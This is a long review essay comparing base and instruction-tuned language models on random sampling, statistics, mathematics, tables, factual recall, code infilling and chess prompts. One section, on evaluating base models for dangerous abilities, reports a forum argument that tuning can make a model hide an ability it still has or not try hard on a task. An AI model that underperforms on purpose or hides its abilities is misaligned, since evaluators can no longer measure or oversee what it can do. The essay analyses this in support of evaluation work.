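Suppose the target is a fair coin and a model answers heads 85 times out of 100. Its distance from the target is ½ × (|0.85 − 0.50| + |0.15 − 0.50|) = 0.35. This is also the share of answers that would have to change to match the target, since 35 of the 100 answers would need to switch from heads to tails. A perfect match scores 0, and a model that always answers heads scores 0.50.

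Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured this distance for three pairs of base and tuned models, with five targets and 200 answers per target. The table gives the base score before the arrow and the tuned score after it. For comparison, the second column gives the score of a model that always picks the most likely answer. For Qwen2.5, the table gives only the tuned scores; the base version averaged 0.20.

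| Target | Same answer every time | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, equally likely | 0.80 | 0.11 → 0.45 | 0.15 → 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.05 → 0.41 | 0.11 → 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 70%, 30% | 0.30 | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 40%, 10%, 0%, 10%, 40% | 0.60 | 0.33 → 0.35 | 0.37 → 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 50%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.50 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.50 |
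| Mean | 0.54 | 0.19 → 0.34 | 0.20 → 0.45 | 0.54 |

Tuning raised the mean distance by 0.15 for Llama, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen. The tuned Qwen scored exactly what a model would score by giving the same answer every time.

The base models also sample poorly. All three had a distance of 0.30 or more on both of the uneven five-way targets. Llama's base model did respectably on the numbers from 1 to 5, with a distance of 0.11, since even a perfect sampler would average about 0.06 with 200 draws. Tuning made the weakness worse, but in one case it helped, reducing Llama's distance on the 70/30 target from 0.15 to 0.02.

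This effect is not specific to RLHF. Public descriptions of the Mistral model mention supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF, yet its gap is larger than that of Llama, which did have RLHF. Jang and colleagues also measured OLMo 2 checkpoints saved during post-training and found that the distance had already grown after supervised fine-tuning.

The design favours the base models in one respect, because they got three worked examples while the tuned models got a chat message with none. The base models were given examples because they don't reliably follow bare instructions. To check how much this mattered, the researchers kept the prompt the same and changed only the weights, adding different fractions of the difference between the tuned and base weights to the base model. For Qwen, the mean distance rose steadily from 0.20 with the base weights to 0.46 with the fully tuned weights. About three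 quarters of the original gap therefore remains when the prompt is the same.

Qwen2.5-Coder is another control, used to test whether any long period of further training would do the same harm. It started from the same base model and continued pretraining on trillions of tokens, largely code. Its mean distance was 0.17, slightly better than the base model's 0.20, while the tuned version scored 0.54. The harm to sampling therefore came with training the model to answer instructions, not with more training on structured text.

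For some models, raising the temperature cannot produce the requested distribution. When GPT-4o was asked for a 70/30 split, the log probabilities of the two answers differed by more than 14. Getting a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's API allows at most 2.

Newer models vary in how well they sample at random. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 attempts, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91% of them. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and the most common, 73, made up 11% of its answers. None of these models has a public base version, so the results show that the problem persists in some products but not how much of it tuning caused.

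### Describing a distribution instead of sampling from it

The same models do far better when they can give all their draws in one reply. When Jang and colleagues asked for 20 draws in a single answer, GPT-4o's mean distance fell from 0.52 to 0.03. The tuned Llama averaged 0.06 on this task and its base version 0.08, so tuning did not harm this ability.

Writing such a list is mostly counting, though. The prompt states the percentages, so a model asked for 70% A can include 14 As in its 20 answers. GPT-4o's lists came out in nearly the same order each time, which shows that it interpreted the request correctly but was composing a list with the right proportions rather than making 20 independent choices. Public opinion is a harder test because the prompt does not contain the answer. On 100 survey questions, the distance between GPT-4o's own estimate of how Americans had answered and the real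 figures was 0.22. When the researchers had it answer as 100 different people and pooled the replies, the distance was 0.46. They also tested some pairs of a person and a question 50 times each, and for more than half of these pairs GPT-4o gave the same reply every time.

The evidence is more favorable to tuned models on a separate question, whether tuning changes a model's knowledge of real populations. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tests this knowledge with a benchmark built from ten large American datasets on subjects such as health, income, crime and drug use. One question is whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. The researchers either read off the probabilities the model gives to yes and no, or ask it to choose a range for the percentage. A score of 100 means the model's answers are statistically indistinguishable from the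 data, and 0 means they are no better than an uninformed guess.

On 94 questions that combined two to five traits, such as diabetes by age, sex and income, every tuned model did at least as well as its base version. More individual scores rose from zero than fell, and the drops were mainly for DeepSeek and Gemma 3. Plečko and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes no substantial difference to this kind of knowledge.

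These results are weaker evidence against a loss than they appear, because the base models had little statistical knowledge to lose. When the researchers read off answer probabilities, the best models averaged 17 out of 100 on these questions, and asking for a percentage raised the best average only to 33. On a subset of the questions, predicting the national average for everyone would score 46. The scale also stops at zero, so a base model that already scores zero cannot score lower after tuning. Sorensen and colleagues used a measure with no such floor and found that tuned models were further than base models from the real distributions in nearly every case. The benchmark does show that the base models lacked a large store of statistical knowledge for tuning to erase.

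### Training tuned models to sample

If tuned models still represent the distributions they fail to sample from, further training should be able to correct their sampling. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. The paper labels the models "Base" before this training, but most were already tuned. The experiment therefore shows how much tuned models can improve, but not how they compare with pretrained ones.

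Calibration Fine-Tuning uses prompts that ask for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters. In one version, a program calculates the correct probability of every next token, and the model trains to match these probabilities. If the valid answers are 10, 12 and 20, all equally likely, and each digit is a token, the first digit should be 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3. After a 1, the digits 0 and 2 should each have probability 1/2. In the other version, the program draws a number from the distribution and the model trains on it as the correct answer, with a fresh draw each time the prompt repeats. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and it took about ten times as many updates to reach similar results.

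The researchers tested the models on 12 types of distribution left out of training, including one with four separate peaks. They sorted each model's 1,000 answers and measured how far, on average, each answer was from the value at the same rank in a perfect sample. This error fell by a median factor of two to four. Rewording the prompt did not remove the gain.

Some of the improvement carried over to requests that state no distribution, such as naming a random city or animal. With the version that uses exact token probabilities, the share of different answers among 100 attempts rose from 11% to 49% for Qwen3 14B and from 6% to 40% for Gemma 3 27B. It rose for 9 of the 12 models, though one of those increases was not statistically significant. It fell sharply for both Llama models, whose answers had been among the most varied before training. The training is useful when nobody can list the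 valid answers in advance. It isn't worthwhile for a plain list of numbers, since an ordinary random number generator is exact and needs almost no computation.

Perplexity on ordinary text also improved or held steady in 11 of the 12 models, although they were trained only on short numerical answers. Gemma 3 12B's perplexity fell from 56.6 to 36.3. This suggests part of the rise in perplexity after tuning comes from excess confidence, which light training can remove without teaching the model anything about the texts.

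The clearest decline was in arithmetic, where scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell substantially. The average over five general tests was also lower for most of the models. It rose from 0.68 to 0.72 for Qwen3 14B but fell from 0.46 to 0.33 for GPT-OSS 20B. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that the models learned to answer briefly because every training answer was a number with no reasoning before it. If so, the loss comes from the form of the training data, and mixing in worked solutions might prevent it. They did not try that, so it remains possible that training a model to spread its probability reduces the precision that arithmetic needs.

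## Mathematics, tables, code and requested formats

School mathematics problems and gaps in computer programs each have a single answer that a model could know in advance, unlike forecasts or random draws. Comparisons of base and tuned models disagree most on such tasks. In one paper, tuning appears to lower one model's score on a mathematics test by 33 points and raise another model's score on a different mathematics test by 38. Much of the disagreement comes from the format of the answers. A scoring program marks a right answer wrong if it can't find or recognise it, so the score reflects both skill at the task and the ability to write in the format the program requires.

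### School mathematics with and without examples

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight base models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their tuned versions. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, every model reasoned step by step, with either zero or eight worked examples in the prompt. A problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts gave the right answer. The base score comes first in each cell.

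| Model | No examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5% → 84.8% | 83.3% → 85.8% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 86.5% → 72.0% | 93.3% → 90.1% |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7% → 61.9% | 73.9% → 81.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7% → 67.9% | 93.0% → 96.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% → 67.0% | 96.2% → 97.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% → 58.2% | 95.4% → 91.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.6% → 69.9% | 97.1% → 95.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9% → 67.6% | 97.9% → 95.8% |

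Without examples in the prompt, the base model led in seven of the eight pairs, by as much as 32.67 points for Llama 3 70B. With eight examples, four of the tuned models led, and no base model led by more than 4 points. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models depend more on particular prompting patterns than on their own reasoning.

The tuned models' scores without examples seem unlikely to be accurate measurements of arithmetic, though. The tuned Qwen3 0.6B solved 84.8% of the problems, while the tuned Kimi K2, which has more than a thousand times as many parameters, solved 67.6%. Four large tuned models from three developers scored between 67% and 70%. Something other than mathematical ability probably made these large models get about a third of the problems wrong.

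### The best of twenty attempts

The score in the table is pass@20, a case of pass@k, which is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

> pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, so it scores 50% however many attempts it gets. Another model solves each problem one time in five, so it scores 20% with a single attempt but 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%, with 20 attempts. Pass@20 therefore favours a model whose attempts vary, even if most of them are wrong.

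Munjal and colleagues sampled the base models in a way that produced much more varied answers. They used CoT decoding, which takes the 20 most likely first tokens of an answer and continues each with the most likely text, so every attempt starts differently. They sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, which turns 60 to 40 odds between two tokens into more than 3,000 to 1. The tuned models in effect made the same attempt 20 times. The researchers leave a comparison with matched sampling to future work. When Bai and colleagues gave both versions the best of several sampling settings in their 2022 code test, RLHF raised pass@k at every k. A later section covers whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

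Low variety cannot be the whole explanation, since the same tuned models reached 96% at the same temperature once the prompt included examples. The answer format is a more likely cause. The researchers told the tuned models to return a JSON object with their reasoning in one field and a "short and direct answer" in another. Base models wrote freely, and a small helper model then extracted the first final answer. The scorer might have marked "18 dollars" wrong when the reference answer was "18", and a tuned model whose attempts were nearly identical would then have failed all 20 times. Worked examples would have shown the model the expected form.

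Asking for JSON does not normally lower accuracy by anywhere near 30 points. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a request for JSON raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B from 90.9% to 95.1% and lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B from 83.9% to 80.5%. If the format caused the drop, the problem was probably what the models put in the answer field or how the scorer read it. This is a guess, because Munjal and colleagues published audited answers only for another test and do not say whether they used the tuned models' chat templates. It fits the Apertus developers' tests, in which all five tuned models beat their base versions on GSM8K by 8 to 34 points.

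### Medical calculations and altered problems

Giving the models an example did not close the gap on MedCalc, a set of more than 1,000 clinical calculations. Base models outscored their tuned versions in six of eight pairs without an example and in seven of eight with one. With one example, the base Kimi K2 scored 89.4% and the tuned version 74.8%.

Lucky guesses may explain much of this. On the diagnosis questions, without an example, the base Qwen3 0.6B scored 93.3% and the tuned Kimi K2 68.3%. Many of the scores that doctors use for diagnosis add up a few points, so the answer is a small whole number, and 20 different guesses can cover most of the possibilities. Dates are much harder to guess, and on those the base Qwen3 0.6B scored 5.0% and its tuned version 28.3%. The published tables also seem to contain a copying error, because the base Qwen3 8B without an example and the base Qwen3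 0.6B with one have identical scores in all seven categories.

On Math-500, which contains harder mathematics problems, tuning helped the small models a great deal, raising Llama 3 3B from 29.0% to 67.2%. For large models, the result depended on the scoring program. Qwen3 14B lost 10.8 points after tuning under one program and 0.8 under another. One of the programs treated two ways of typesetting a quarter as different answers, and both marked "C" wrong where the answer key had "(C)".

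The researchers also gave tuned models 279 problems from Math-Perturb Hard, which alters Math-500 problems so that memorised solution methods no longer work. Kimi K2's score fell from 94.2% to 76.3%, and Llama 3 70B's from 59.8% to 22.2%. Munjal and colleagues read this as a sign that tuned models generalise poorly. However, they report no base-model scores on the altered problems, which may simply be harder, so these drops don't show the effect of tuning.

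### Predicting a missing entry in a table

Base models can also fail badly when the prompt contains examples. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) tested this on 119 datasets. The model was given four complete table rows as text and had to fill in one column of another row. They compared three versions of Llama 3 8B: the base model, a version they fine-tuned on 50,000 general instructions (the Alpaca data) and no tables, and Tabula-8B, which other researchers had trained on about 4 million tables.

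A sensible baseline for such a classification task is the accuracy from always guessing the most common class. In a dataset on strokes, 94.9% of the patients had the same outcome, so Tabula-8B's score of 94.9% was no better than guessing that outcome every time. Across the 119 datasets, this baseline would average about 57%.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | Difference from commonest class | Datasets where it did no better than commonest class |
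|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 47.7% | −9.4 points | 75.6% |
| Tuned on general instructions | 58.6% | +1.6 points | 60.5% |
| Trained on tables (Tabula-8B) | 63.5% | +6.5 points | 50.4% |

General instruction tuning accounted for about 11 of the 16 points that separate Tabula-8B from the base model. The remaining 5 are doubtful because the training tables contained some of the test data. For one dataset, they included all 753 test rows with their answers.

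Instruction tuning improved the model's score, but the gain may have little to do with reading tables. The score rose from well below to just above what the model would get by always guessing the most common class, without looking at the row. Gorla and Puduppully suggest that tuning taught the model to understand task descriptions and follow a mapping from inputs to outputs.

Another experiment also suggests that format matters. In another group of datasets, the model had to say which of four ranges a number fell into. On 26 of these, the instruction-tuned model did 5.6 points better than always guessing the most common class. Adding 10,000 training examples in this format, from other datasets, raised its lead to 25.8 points, compared with 34.0 for Tabula-8B. On the 14 datasets that did not involve share prices or similar financial data, the two models performed equally well.

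The study used only supervised tuning, so it provides no evidence about RLHF. It also scored only the top answer, so it does not conflict with Sorensen and colleagues' finding that tuned models assigned worse probabilities to the entries of a chemical table.

### Recalling facts in a fixed pattern

The most direct challenge to the idea that tuning changes only form comes from a contest in filling a database from memory. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) had models complete a pattern instead of answering a question. One prompt gives the areas of Lake Victoria and Lake Constance in two sentences of the same form, then begins a third about Vygozero, a Russian lake, and stops just before the figure.

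They tested four pairs of base and tuned models on 100 questions about areas, using the same completion prompts for both versions and drawing 8 to 12 answers to each question. An answer within 5% of the true value counted as correct. They also ran their whole system, which covers six kinds of fact and is scored from 0 to 1, with the base weights and then with the tuned weights.

| Model | Most frequent answer correct | Cost of tuned weights in the whole system |
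|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% → 32% | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% → 58% | 0.085 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% → 64% | 0.000 |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% → 66% | 0.016 |

This comparison avoids the main problems with the GSM8K comparison because the base and tuned models had the same prompt, sampling and answer extraction. Chatting with the tuned Gemma 3 27B instead of giving it the pattern raised its score only slightly, to 59%.

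Khalil and Mourad write that the tuned Gemma 3 models forgot facts. The share of questions answered correctly in at least one sample fell from 95% to 69% for the 27B model and from 84% to 47% for the 12B model. Less varied sampling could lower this share without any forgetting, but it would not have made the most frequent answer so much less accurate, so tuning did more than sharpen the models' probabilities. Still, a fact that does not appear in a dozen samples may remain in the weights, and other prompts or a little fine-tuning might bring it out.

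The loss varies greatly with the tuning. Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B are the same size, but Gemma 2 lost 8 points on areas while Gemma 3 lost 30, and Gemma 2 lost nothing in the whole system. Four pairs are too few to tell which kind of tuning is typical.

### Filling gaps in code and completing functions

Programmers use language models for code in at least two ways that tuning affects differently. In infilling, the model sees the code before and after a gap and fills it in. Many base models for code learn this in pretraining, with special markers for the code on each side of the gap. In completion, the model gets the start of a function, usually with a plain-English description of what the function should do, and writes the rest.

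Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on filling gaps in code (SAFIM and ClassEval infilling) and completing functions (BigCodeBench and ClassEval completion). Each table cell gives the percentage of problems solved by the base version, then by the tuned one.

| Size | SAFIM | ClassEval infilling | BigCodeBench | ClassEval completion |
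|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 39.6 → 40.2 | 74.9 → 67.4 | 26.2 → 29.6 | 37.9 → 48.7 |
| 7B | 48.0 → 46.4 | 79.9 → 74.9 | 39.7 → 46.5 | 35.9 → 58.3 |
| 14B | 62.9 → 55.3 | 82.5 → 78.8 | 51.8 → 57.5 | 36.1 → 63.6 |
| 32B | 69.7 → 57.4 | 84.2 → 80.1 | 54.6 → 59.9 | 54.8 → 59.6 |

Seven of the eight infilling scores fell and all eight completion scores rose. ClassEval infilling counts only the exact missing line as correct, even when an alternative is equally good, whereas SAFIM accepts any code that works. *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (2025) cites earlier studies that also found tuned models weaker than base models pretrained on infilling.

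The loss on SAFIM was far larger for another family, DeepSeek-Coder, whose 33B model fell from 64.3% to 11.0% after tuning. The tuned model still did well at completion, so it probably had not lost that much programming skill. Chang and colleagues read samples of failed answers from the 6.7B version, which had dropped from 60.3% to 23.6%. Extra code, such as a needless new function, accounted for 10% of the base model's failures and 58% of the tuned model's. The tuned models often fail because they do not stop where the gap ends. By contrast, most of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's failures on SAFIM came from wrong or incomplete code both before and after tuning.

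Part of the gain on completion also comes from cleaner output. Among the ClassEval completion failures that the researchers read, 52% of the base Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's mixed irrelevant text into the code, compared with 6% of the tuned model's. When the researchers fine-tuned the base model on about 3,750 examples of public instruction data, its score on the same test rose from 35.9% to 50.5%. That is too little data to teach much programming, but enough to teach a model to write one function and nothing else. More instruction data did not steadily improve the results. By the end of the training, the BigCodeBench score had fallen from 39.7% to 27.9%, although Qwen's own tuning had raised it.

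The infilling loss disappears with further training. In *From Output to Evaluation*, Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg (2025) asked tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models in plain words to fill gaps in Python functions. The 7B model averaged 30.0% on HumanEval Infilling, even after a program had trimmed its answers. They then fine-tuned the base and tuned versions on the same million or so examples of gap filling, after which the base version scored 63.6% and the tuned version 64.2%. At 32B, the tuned version again scored slightly higher, 69.4% against 68.1%. The million examples could have retaught the skill, but tuning evidently left no lasting handicap here. In Li and colleagues' experiment on ordinary text, however, tuned models still trailed base models after the same further training.

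### JSON, tool calls and extraction

There is much less evidence on requested formats. Tests of JSON output and of extracting facts from documents mostly cover models sold as assistants, as Singh and colleagues' ranking of 21 models did, so we cannot tell from them what tuning changed. Tuned models almost certainly follow such requests better, because base models do not reliably follow instructions. It is not known whether the values they extract are also more often correct.

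Software can force even a base model to produce valid JSON by blocking every token that would break the format's rules. A tester could use this to remove formatting from the comparison, but it can also make the content worse. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.5% when the prompt asked for JSON and 55.2% when software enforced it. Qwen3 8B lost only 1.2 points. A comparison with enforced JSON could therefore measure how much the enforcement affects each version.

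*ContractBench* (2026) sets 33 tasks that a model can complete only by calling tools in a prescribed way. All ten base models scored zero, including one with 72 billion parameters. The paper treats this as its cleanest evidence that the behaviour it tests comes from post-training. However, the base models had no format for calling a tool, so their scores don't show whether they could have handled the rest of the task.

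### Whether to test base models for hidden abilities

This uncertainty matters to developers who test models for dangerous abilities before release. *run evals on base models too*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, opens by noting that Google DeepMind ran such tests only on tuned models. The opening post argues that RLHF can train a model to stop showing an ability without removing it. Its example is a hypothetical chess program that trainers reward for putting up a good fight and punish for winning. The program would get a low rating but would still need most of its chess knowledge to lose convincingly.

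In the main reply, a commenter argues that tuning improves the abilities that matter most, because developers want models to be good at software work and at acting as agents. The commenter expects base models to do worse at large open-ended tasks even with careful prompting, but concedes that a tuned model might refuse, or not try hard, at something like designing a bioweapon. For such tasks, the commenter recommends testing a "helpful-only" model, which is tuned to perform as well as possible without safety restrictions. The post's author agrees that such a model would outscore the base model, possibly by a lot, but is uneasy about creating it.

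Both sides cite an experiment by METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do. METR built a simple agent, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer, and gave it 195 tasks such as repairing a server or building a small website. The agent succeeded on 5% of the tasks with the base version of GPT-4 and 30% with the tuned version of June 2023, a gain about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

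The base model's prompt included a demonstration of how the agent should behave, which made the comparison somewhat fairer. But METR spent only a day or two improving that prompt and thinks better results were likely possible. It also chose some of the tasks because an agent using a tuned model could solve at least some tasks of that type. The true gap is probably smaller than the measured one, though closing most of it would take a very large improvement in prompting.

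The two positions concern different skills, so they conflict less than they seem to. Tuning helped with agent tasks and with writing functions from a description, which developers train for. Base models did better at filling gaps in code and at completing a pattern with a remembered fact, which few people ask of a chat assistant. Standard tests will mostly miss such losses because, according to the RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, popular benchmarks reflect the training goals of their time.

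Another commenter in the forum discussion adds a reason to expect this division. If a model learns a skill mainly in pretraining, prompts that resemble the text it learned from should bring out that skill best. The commenter's example is chess, which appears in the training data mostly as written records of games.

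## Chess games written as lists of moves

The idea that RLHF harms performance on structured text became widely known through chess. In September 2023, users found that one OpenAI model played chess well, while the company's chat models, including the more advanced GPT-4, kept making illegal moves. Many blamed RLHF, but the evidence for that is weak because the models also differed in how people could prompt them and perhaps in their training data. A year later, a blogger got a chat model to play much better just by changing the prompt.

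### How a game becomes text

Players record games in Portable Game Notation (PGN). A record starts with lines giving the players' names and ratings, followed by numbered moves:

> 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5

The list "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5" records the opening moves of a game. In a square's name, the letter gives the column and the digit gives the row. White moves a pawn to e4 and Black moves one to e5. White then moves a knight (N) to f3, Black moves a knight to c6, and White moves a bishop (B) to b5. If the text stops after "3.", predicting White's next move is the same kind of task as continuing a number series. To play a game, a program adds the model's move and the opponent's reply to the text, then has the model continue it again.

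The record contains no picture of the board, so to produce legal moves the model has to work out from earlier moves where each piece stands, not just copy the style of the notation. For example, White's bishop could reach b5 only because White's first move had cleared a pawn out of its way.

### The discovery of September 2023

Slatton (2023) first tried to build a chess program with GPT-4, using long instructions, descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning. The program lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. On 18 September, Slatton reported that a new model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played at an Elo rating of about 1,800. The prompt imitated the record of a grandmaster game, and the model continued it.

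Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings:

> expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, a player rated 1,800 should average 0.64 against an opponent rated 1,700 and 0.24 against one rated 2,000. Slatton's model beat a version of the chess engine Stockfish weakened to about 1,700 and lost to one weakened to about 2,000. This fits the estimate of 1,800, but Slatton entered the moves by hand and played only a few games.

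Larger tests gave similar ratings. Adam Karvonen had the model play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and also estimated its rating at about 1,800. The model made roughly 8,000 moves, 99.7% of them legal. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) collected 878 games by four OpenAI models and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating at about 1,750.

Acher also reported that 16% of this model's games against Stockfish (70 of 439) were illegal. That sounds much worse than Karvonen's figure, but only six of the games ended with a move that the position did not allow. In 53 others, the model wrote a result where a move should have been, usually "1-0", meaning that White had won. It was nearly always playing Black in these games, and Stockfish rated its position as lost or very bad in all but four of the 48 that Acher checked. Real records often end this way because players resign.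 Another six games broke off partway through a pawn promotion, probably because Acher had limited each reply to five or six tokens, and five broke off at the start of a comment.

*Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) showed that the model predicted the moves likely to appear in a game record rather than the moves most likely to win. When White opened with the Bongcloud, a joke opening that brings the king out on the second move, the model played the Bongcloud back, one of the worst replies available. Carlini suggests that people who play the Bongcloud are rarely in a serious game, so their opponents often reply with it too.

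In another test, Carlini gave the model the same positions with two different histories, the real game and a legal but absurd sequence of moves. The model solved only about half as many positions after the absurd sequences. It may have predicted weak moves because the absurd sequences resembled play by weak players, or it may have tracked the pieces less accurately. The moves leading to a position make almost no difference to an ordinary chess engine.

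### What else differed between the models

As Carlini notes, OpenAI had tuned gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to follow instructions, so it is not a base model. It may well have had RLHF too, as the earlier text-davinci-003 did. Slatton called it a "pure completion model" and blamed RLHF for the chat models' poor play, but the comparison was between differently tuned models. OpenAI has not released the base versions needed to see what tuning changed.

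The models also differed in how users could prompt them. OpenAI let users send raw text to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but GPT-4 accepted only chat messages. For this reason, *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with Carlini's prompt but could not test GPT-4.

Acher first tried sending game records to the chat models, but they tended to explain the game instead of making a move. Acher then told them they were grandmasters and sent each move as a separate message. In the printed example, both players' moves carry the user's label, so none are marked as the model's own. In the post, Acher calls the results the first solid evidence that training for chat makes GPT worse at chess. But the model, the prompt and the interface all changed together, so the results cannot show which caused the difference.

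The interface alone does not explain the good play either. Acher also tested text-davinci-003, which accepts raw text, and 72 of its 73 games contained illegal moves. The median game lasted 12 moves. RLHF could still have caused this failure, since text-davinci-003 was trained with it, but so could training on fewer chess games.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, all by players rated 1,800 or higher. Karvonen, posting as karvonenadam, guesses that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from a similar collection, which would help explain why it plays so much better than text-davinci-003. GPT-4's poor play is more puzzling, because it had definitely seen many good games. Something about its tuning or the way people prompted it must have hurt its play.

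An OpenAI employee, Boris Power, had also written that "ELO is around 1800", which Slatton took to be about GPT-4. If Power meant the base version, the contrast with the chat version would be the strongest evidence in this case that tuning hurt GPT-4's chess. But Power added that nothing had been published, and he didn't give any games, the prompt or the model version.

### Open models before and after tuning

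In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight tested 13 models against Stockfish at its lowest setting. Again, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did far better than the others. Llama 3.2 3B lost all 50 of its games, and both the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B did only slightly better, according to Dataconomy (2024). Rauno notes in *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight* that the gap between base and chat models was much smaller in other families than in OpenAI's.

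These results are evidence against the idea that any large base model plays good chess until tuning ruins it. They provide little evidence about how much damage tuning can do, because a base model that loses nearly every game has little skill to damage. Dynomight considered the idea that tuning ruins chess skill along with three other possibilities: that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had seen more chess, that its architecture was different, and that different kinds of training data compete with each other.

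The prompt may also have lowered the base models' performance. Dynomight gave every model the same query, according to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024). A commenter on Rauno's post objected that this query was written as an instruction, which is not how testers normally prompt a base model. Given only a game record, the base models might have outperformed their tuned versions.

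A later paper, *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), reports that tuned models formatted their answers better than base models and scored higher on chess tests. The tuned Qwen2.5 7B also stayed ahead of its base version when the researchers trained both on chess with reinforcement learning. However, they gave the models a description of the current position and a list of legal moves, so the task was to follow instructions about a position. The results therefore do not show whether tuning makes a model worse at continuing a game record.

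### Better chess from the same chat models

The best evidence that chat models keep some hidden chess ability comes from Dynomight's second round of tests. Willison (2024) reports in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* that Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by changing the prompt. The two changes that helped most were including three examples, each with a partial game and a legal next move, and having the model repeat all the moves of the game before adding its own.

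Repeating the moves turns the chat task back into something close to text completion, because GPT-4o writes out the whole game so far and then continues it with the next move. Dynomight did not change the model's weights in these prompt tests, so GPT-4o must already have had the skill it showed with the new prompt.

GPT-4o could still have lost some ability in tuning. It is newer than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and its base version might have played much better than either model. Matching the older model shows that GPT-4o kept much of its skill, but only a test of its base version could show whether it lost any.

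Other trials with chat models found large effects from the prompt. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes a prompt that brought ChatGPT to about 1,000 Elo, with consistently legal play for the first 20 to 30 moves. In *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, the researchers fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo on chess with two types of prompt, and it played far better with one than with the other. A tester who fine-tuned a chat model with the worse type could easily conclude that the model had permanently lost its chess ability.

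### How language models play in 2025 and 2026

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, which helps a great deal in chess. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. The models could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves. They lost if they repeatedly failed to give a valid command or move, which the table lists as a rule failure.

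| Model | Won | Drawn | Lost through rule failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 reasoning models | 45.4% | 30.2% | 24.4% |
| Average of 29 other models | 0.7% | 24.6% | 71.9% |
| o3, medium effort | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.3% | 16.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 90.0% | 0% |

In tests by Kolasani and colleagues, GPT-4o followed the rules but won only one game against an opponent that moved at random, although Dynomight had got it to play nearly as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The prompts probably account for much of the difference. Kolasani and colleagues gave the models no record of the earlier moves, so GPT-4o could not treat the game as a text to continue.

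The researchers also estimated a rating of about 758 for o3 at low effort from games against a chess engine. This rating can't be compared with the 1,750 to 1,800 of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because the engines and rating scales differ and o3 saw only the current position. Small changes to the task could also affect scores a lot. The average score of o4-mini at low effort against the random player rose from 73.3% to 96.7% when the prompt supplied the board and legal moves and the model only had to choose a move. Adding the earlier moves to the standard set-up raised the score only to 76.7%.

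Results from 2026 are also mixed. In *ChatGPT is about FIDE 1600*, Anand reports that GPT-5.5, with extended thinking, beat Stockfish at skill level 6 after a few attempts. The rating in the title is a guess based on that win. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, a blog post by jonathan (2026), covers ChessBench, a public chess test for language models. According to the post, current models are barely at novice level and sometimes make illegal moves, which competent human players almost never do.

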